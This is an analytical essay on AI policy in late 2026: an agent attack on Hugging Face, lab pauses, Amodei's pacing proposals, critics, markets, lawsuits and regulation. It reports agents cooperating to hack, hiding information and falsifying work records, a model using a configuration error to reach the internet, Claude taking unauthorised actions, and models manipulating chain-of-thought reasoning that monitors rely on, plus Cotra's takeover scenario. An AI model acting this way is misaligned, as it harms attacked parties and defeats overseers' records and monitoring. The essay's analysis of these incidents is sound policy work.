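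The agents also tampered with the records of their own work. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false entries, though the entries were small tests and easy to notice. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says the agents were trying to fool a program and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But people would have relied on the same records to find out what had happened.

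The agents could have done all this without wanting power or survival. A reader of Cotra's account suggested that they were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped. Omohundro similarly explained why a machine with a harmless goal might do harmful things. This explanation is not very reassuring, because companies train agents to try hard.

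The investigation provides much less evidence about whether competition was to blame. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the quality of its safeguards, so they could not say whether haste had kept the company from isolating its agents properly. Another reader asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines with no outside connection. Although the attack is strong evidence that control is unproven, it remains weak evidence that rivalry made the problem worse until someone answers that question.

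Cotra (2026) gives her personal view of the incident in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and stolen answers. After seeing the scale of their cooperation, she felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought that within another six months the most capable agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then bring newer models into it and corrupt the systems meant to detect them. Nobody has an agreed way to measure how close a takeover is, and her scenario needs every step to succeed. But her surprise is informative because she studies such risks professionally and had still expected much less.

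OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, and it could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators had so much material that they had to give most of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit to thinking while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since asked for more access in such cases, so that investigators can run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour.

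### OpenAI's chief scientist on alignment and monitoring

On 6 September, in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) explained why he expected more trouble. He described two common methods of alignment training and a weakness in each. Developers can reward a model for actions that fit a set of written principles, but the model may not apply those principles in cases the developers didn't think of. The agents that attacked Hugging Face obeyed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other things they had been taught. Developers can also train a model on text that encourages good character. But if they then train it hard enough to achieve difficult goals, it can learn to distort its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goals.

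Since neither method is reliable, developers need to see when one has failed. OpenAI's main tool for this is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish anything in this reasoning, so that the model has no incentive to hide its intentions there. Pachocki reported that the tool was becoming less dependable because models now mix their reasoning with conversations and other work that developers have to supervise, and are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do much more than before without writing out any reasoning.

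He concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling its models at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He wrote that OpenAI would on its own hold back further scaling "as needed", but did not say what would make that necessary.

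In the same essay, Pachocki described the competitive pressure on his own company. He wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He stressed that he was not calling a great acceleration the right choice for the field as a whole.

On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI also published figures on how fast its research was going. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, contrasts the essay's call for restraint with the company's report that agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of work by a person. According to Fortune (2026), each researcher was running more experiments in mid-August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents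 four to eight hours had needed human help.

In China, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI frighten us", 2026) called Pachocki's argument circular. Pachocki admits that he can't reliably monitor his models, but plans to build an automated AI researcher to help solve alignment. If he can't understand this researcher either, why should he trust its solution? The objection has force because, although people can sometimes check an answer without understanding the mind that produced it, as with a mathematical proof, no one has a comparable check for whether an AI system will behave well in a new situation.

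The article also objected to Pachocki's remark that AI is "grown more than designed", arguing that people remain responsible for the result because they choose the data and the training objective and can switch the training off. People do remain responsible, but OpenAI had made all of those choices before July and still did not get the behaviour it intended.

### A resignation and an estimate

Two days after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27, worked on the first stage of model training, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

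Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarises Coxon's argument that both companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure on it. Coxon did not accuse either company of faking that work. In his view, researchers see the danger clearly but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, also reports his point that Anthropic was racing to be first because it believed it was the only responsible company. In 2015, Altman had wanted "someone other than Google" to get there first, and OpenAI was the result.

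Coxon's departure is good evidence that he was sincere. Sceptics often say that talk of danger helps to sell AI products by making them sound more powerful, but Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and he had given up a career that such marketing would have helped. Outsiders can learn less from his departure about what the companies did, because he complained about their priorities and not about a particular test that one of them had skipped.

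Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Stanciuc also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

Hubinger's estimate is far higher than those from the forecasting tournaments, where the highest estimate for a disaster killing at least 800 million people by 2030 was 0.35 per cent. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over the decade, a little over 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, more than ten times the tournaments' highest figure. The gap would be smaller if most of the danger came later, when AI is more capable. Past cases cannot settle which estimate is closer, and Hubinger was giving a personal judgement.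 His remark about the missing plan deserves more weight than his number, because he was describing the state of his own team's work and saying so did not help his employer.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed a plan for carrying out the July statement's idea. He gave two reasons to slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not see the attack as one company's failure, because similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

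By pacing he did not mean a halt. Companies would keep training models, but would take the time to make them safe and to let outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
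2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that their access would be permanent. This was the only step Amodei took without waiting for anyone else, and it does not by itself slow Anthropic down. Limits on speed would come with the second step, when rivals would accept them too. The September plan is consistent with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause alone. The evaluators would still be useful, because an agreement to slow down needs someone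 to check that every company is keeping it.

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the failures that worry him, so he now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

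This is a good reason to think that laboratory research would benefit more from a delay now than it would have in 2023. It is a weaker answer to that year's pause letter, which called for time to develop shared rules and independent auditing as well as to do research. Companies and governments could have started on the rules and auditing with the much simpler models available then, and Amodei was still asking for both three years later.

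His plan is also limited by the size of the lead over China. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Suppose that American companies are six months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese ones continue at full speed. After a year the Chinese companies will have caught up, and the Americans will have taken twelve months to make six months' worth of progress, a gain of six months, which equals their original lead. Slowing by a different amount would change how soon the lead runs out but not how much time they gain. In April Bessent had put the lead at three to six months, so the year or two that Amodei hoped for would require either a much wider lead or China's agreement. An American slowdown might also slow Chinese companies that train on American models, which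 would gain somewhat more time.

### Nine hours of agreement

Amodei's rivals responded to him the same day. About an hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, had signed the 2023 pause letter. In the early afternoon Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through".

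These replies went further than the 2023 statement on extinction, in which Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had agreed only that the danger was serious. Each now knew that the others said they wanted to go more slowly. If the companies are in an assurance game, that should make each one think its rivals are more likely to be careful. But none of the replies included a speed, a date or a penalty, and a company that meant to keep racing could have posted the same words. Berkowitz suggests that the companies spoke up when they did because proposing their own limits might help them avoid stricter ones. Midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress had discovered that voters wanted action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to pause development and outlaw the most advanced systems.

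### What the critics doubted

Most of the criticism that followed concerned the companies' motives. Karpf granted that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, and agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he rejected letting the industry design its own supervision. He thought that all three steps would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Altman, by contrast, postponed OpenAI's share sale until after 2026, saying that the company had too much safety work to do.

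Karpf was most persuasive on the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth of what the Anthropic employees around them earned, they would soon apply for jobs at the company. If they earned as much, the money would probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

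METR's record supports both sides. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models and accepted limits on what it could examine. It still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and, in November, Anthropic. Voluntary evaluators can therefore publish information that a company would prefer to keep quiet, but only while the company gives them access. A law requiring access would remove that weakness. Amodei asked governments to require the same access at other companies, so he and Karpf disagree more about who should write the state's rules than about whether the state should be involved. Neither thinks the danger is imaginary, and if Karpf is right about self-regulation, the case for outside control becomes stronger.

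Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, doubted that the companies' lobbyists would support what their leaders were saying. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes him on technology companies' long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". He had grounds for suspicion, because Google and OpenAI had both opposed California's SB 1047 after their leaders signed the statement on extinction. Outsiders can check his objection by comparing a company's speeches with the bills it tries to weaken. A mismatch would show that the company's public position was insincere or that its departments disagreed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would be no easier to control, however, and lobbying against safety rules is one of the effects of commercial pressure that the warnings predict.

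Other critics thought a slowdown would protect the companies that were already ahead. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports the concern that a slowdown could consolidate those companies' power just as many smaller firms were trying to catch up. Huxiu made the same complaint on China's behalf, arguing that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and that mandatory audits and standards would entrench the leaders' position in law.

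Whether this is right depends on what a rule limits. Suppose a leader has a capability score of 100 and a follower has 80. If the rule lets each of them gain 10 points a year, the follower will always be 20 points behind. If it instead stops everyone at 100 until someone can show that a more capable model is safe, a follower gaining 10 points a year will catch up in two years. Amodei's phrase about limits on the *rate* of progress suggests the first kind of rule, so the critics have identified a real advantage for Anthropic. A ceiling would answer their complaint, but it would also bring more companies to the limit of what anyone knows how to control. In most of the models of AI races, competitors take less care when more of them are close together in capability.

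On the night of the endorsements, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. "If you don't," he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or a trick for the election season. A company that slowed down alone would have proved that it was serious. But a refusal would prove much less than Sacks claimed, because a company that sincerely preferred shared restraint would also refuse to go first if it expected its rivals to carry on. A better test of the companies' motives was whether they would slow down together once each had said in public that it wanted to.

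## September to December 2026: What happened when companies said they would slow down

The companies did not set a common pace. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training between the summer and the end of November, at different times and usually after something had gone wrong. This refutes the claim that no developer can slow down alone, but it could still be true that rivals, investors and governments keep any lone slowdown too short to make much difference.

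The declarations of 12 September should have changed nothing if the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, but they could matter a good deal if the companies were in an assurance game and believed each other.

### What the companies delayed

The first pauses came before companies declared that they would slow down. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for caution: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety framework defines as critical. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) traced the pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised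 actions. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

These early pauses don't fit either game very well. A company whose agents break into other people's computers has reason to stop and fix the fault whatever its rivals are doing, because it could be sued or the agents could break into its own systems next.

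OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing training and testing of its most capable models. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and was using its most advanced models internally again. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had tightened security and cut off internet access during such training. The pause began at least 23 days before the October announcement, though some of the work may have restarted sooner. OpenAI later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

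On 30 November Amodei announced another delay at Anthropic, for a different reason. The company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. More than 100 staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, were moving to safety and security, after dozens had moved in the preceding months. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

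This is the clearest case in these months of a company slowing down without being forced to. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the race were a prisoner's dilemma, the delay would have been a loss for Anthropic. It makes more sense in an assurance game, since by then Anthropic's main rivals had said they wanted to go more slowly and OpenAI had stopped for a while. But Anthropic did not make its delay depend on theirs, and the day before, the head of Google DeepMind had credited recursive self-improvement for his laboratory's recent gains. Anthropic may have thought its lead was large enough to give some of it up.

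The delay may also have slowed progress less than it seems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits, so the run will start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. The estimate comes from a model with very uncertain inputs, but the reasoning is sound, because a company that postpones one training run without slowing its research recovers much of the lost time.

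### New models in the same months

Customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown. Astra was still unreleased in mid-August but had reached version 6.2 by 17 November, when Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Meta introduced Muse Wonder, its most capable model, on 12 October and added the much cheaper Muse Ember within a month. Anthropic did hold back general release of new frontier models until it had improved the filters that catch misuse, and Constantin reports that this delayed some launches.

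However, a model released in October was trained earlier. The autumn's releases therefore show that the companies kept selling the models they had, but not how much the pauses slowed the development of later ones.

Meta's behaviour fits Fudenberg and Koh's model of continuing competition, in which a firm that is behind races until it catches up and the leader is the first to hold back. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 points on its intelligence index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 65. Meta had also not joined the September endorsements. A slowdown by the leaders gives a company in Meta's position a chance to catch up, which would leave the leaders less able to be careful.

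### Investors and customers

Investors had their first chance to respond on Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay. Nvidia closed down 3.3 per cent and AMD 4 per cent, while the memory makers Micron and Sandisk lost about 5 per cent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). A fund that tracks the Nasdaq index lost only 0.5 per cent. In Asia, SK Hynix fell more than 6 per cent and SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10 per cent, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

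But shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that investors were starting to distinguish companies that need AI spending to keep growing from those that could profit by cutting it. A chip maker loses sales if its customers build fewer data centres, whereas the customers save money. So the stock market does not push every company to move faster. It pushed hardest against a slowdown at companies that sold equipment to AI developers, and those companies were not the ones deciding how fast to train models.

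OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in September, so investors could punish them only indirectly, by selling shares in backers such as SoftBank. Both were preparing to sell shares, and Martin argued in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the fall in AI stocks gave them a strong incentive to keep going even if they sincerely wanted to slow down. He described their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither would slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. This is strictly an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma each company would do better to keep going even if it knew the other would slow down.

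OpenAI then put off its share sale until after 2026, citing its safety work, while Anthropic went ahead on 19 November at $83 a share. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) writes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the price dipped below $83 the following week, but on the morning Anthropic announced its delay, the shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85.

If investors punish restraint, the shares should have fallen. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since other news may have moved the price and six weeks is short next to the years over which a company hopes to earn profits. Anthropic also announced the delay 11 days after the sale, when it already had the buyers' money. Even so, the episode is some evidence that a listed company can postpone a model without an immediate penalty. OpenAI's postponement is harder to interpret, because waiting to sell shares spares a company some pressure from shareholders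 but also denies it money that its rivals can raise.

The calls for slower progress also unsettled some of the start-ups that build on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*. A start-up may have promised its own customers features that depend on the next model. Its worry puts real pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic only if it can switch to a supplier that has not slowed down. It often can, because Meta and Google are still releasing models.

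### The White House and Congress

President Trump rejected a slowdown because of competition with China, and David Sacks refused to grant an antitrust exemption that would have let the companies agree to slow down. On 29 September, the administration and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. The first step in Amodei's September plan was for every company to admit outside evaluators, and he saw the accord as support for steps like that.

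The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, but credible audits could make such a limit easier to agree on if the companies are in an assurance game, where each would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. The audits would help little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by racing whatever the others do, because the commitments are voluntary and a company that broke them would face no obvious penalty. The companies will also hire their own auditors, a problem Karpf raised about evaluators. Nobody can yet say how thorough the audits will be, because the first deadline is the end of December.

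In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the magazine Reason in November, objected that the bill's definition would cover existing products. By then, Casar was calling a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

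A ban would remove the dilemma between American companies, since none could gain by defecting without breaking the law, but it would not bind Chinese companies. The bill had not passed by early December, though Lotz observed that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. If Berkowitz was right that the companies proposed limits to avoid stricter ones, they supported regulation more out of fear of Congress than out of trust in their rivals. Neither of the simple games would capture that motive, because neither includes a legislature.

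### Sued for slowing down and for not being careful

On 18 September, six days after the endorsements, a group of plaintiffs brought an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that the four coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. The suit relies on an old theory that when competitors agree to produce less, buyers get less for their money. American courts usually condemn such agreements without asking whether the reduction was reasonable. In this case, subscribers would keep paying the same fee for models that improved more slowly.

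The suit's weakest point is its claim that the companies had an agreement. Competitors may lawfully do the same thing at the same time, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts beyond parallel behaviour that suggest a deal. Four executives had praised the same idea on the same day, but in public and without naming a speed or a date. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused at different times and new models kept arriving, which does not look like a cartel either. A subscriber would also struggle to put a price on a better model that nobody had built. Private messages showing a common plan between the companies could change this assessment.

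If the plaintiffs proved an agreement, the companies could not count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because low bids endangered the public. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and one of them thought this case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition.

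Most of those experts nevertheless opposed an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out. Another thought developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives and should be regulated in advance. Many preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a letter in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a proposed agreement.

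Antitrust law therefore explains only part of what happened. It gives companies a good reason not to negotiate a common speed limit in private, but it does not stop a company from slowing down alone or Congress from imposing one limit on all of them.

California applied pressure in the other direction. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI can satisfy both suits by being careful on its own. If California wins, companies will have to pay for some of the harm they cause to outsiders. But this case was possible because Hugging Face survived the attack and could identify the culprit, which might not be true of the victims of the worst kind of accident.

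### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

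The public record does not settle who is right. The company may have fired the three employees for mishandling valuable secrets, or it may have used its secrecy rules against people who embarrassed it. Neither account shows that a rival's progress led to the dismissals, so they are poor evidence about a race. They matter more for the remedies, because auditors and embedded evaluators work best when employees tell them what to look for. Employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute about such contacts may say less.

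### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei announced the six-week delay in his second essay on pacing, which was mainly an outline for a federal law. It has five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
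3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
4. A waiting period limits how fast AI can improve AI.
5. Capabilities may pass certain thresholds only if safety and security improve with them.

In the fourth and newest part, Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. For years, AI companies have used models to write code that filters data, and few people object. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should let it happen. To draw a line between the two, he proposes that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and that an agency should be able to extend the wait.

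Suppose a new model would double the speed of a company's research, but the company must wait 60 days to use it. During the wait, the company does 60 days of work with its old model instead of the equivalent of 120. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing work in 30 days, so the wait delays its research by 30 days. If the new model sped up research by only a tenth, the delay would be between five and six days. The limit therefore delays research most when AI is accelerating it most, which is when people need the time.

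Lifland supports the idea. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to significant ones, a company could avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and the wait could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lifland expects it to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company keeps it up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had compared the companies to a driver in thick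 fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down. If six more generations of models were enough to reach a dangerous level, as he supposes, the waits would total 84 days, and by the calculation above the actual delay might be only half that.

### What critics made of the essay

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that people can make the risks very small by building AI carefully, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that competent management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

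Mowshowitz's sharper criticism concerns the race to the top. Amodei admits that Anthropic can influence other companies' practices for the better more strongly when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is pushing its rivals both to race towards superintelligence and to copy its safeguards. He believes those safeguards are inadequate, which would make this a bad trade. It is also partly unnecessary, since Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still influence others, though less strongly. Anthropic's six-week delay gives this objection some force, because if the company can give up some of its lead for safety now, it has to explain why it valued that lead so highly before.

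Despite these differences, Amodei and Mowshowitz both want states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does. They also want companies that obey a safety law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

Lifland doubts that precautions at home can provide enough time, because he thinks learning to align superintelligence with high confidence will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China still raced, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. His plan would test whether the rivalry is an assurance game, in which each country would stop if it trusted the other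 to stop. Amodei's plan risks less if China is determined to win, but gives China less reason to believe that America would stop.

OpenAI proposed a different limit on the same day to address the same problem. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower score is better, and a score of 8 means the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. The measure is simple, but better tools or longer reasoning can make a model much more capable without improving its text prediction, so a company could stay within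 the limit while its AI kept becoming more capable.

OpenAI says shared rules are needed so that cautious companies are not left behind. But the proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Amodei's law would have penalties. He wants every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next, but he committed Anthropic to 14. Some of the difference may be ordinary caution about an untested rule. The rest gives a rough idea of how much he thinks competition matters, since he believes the industry needs that time but Anthropic will not give it up alone.
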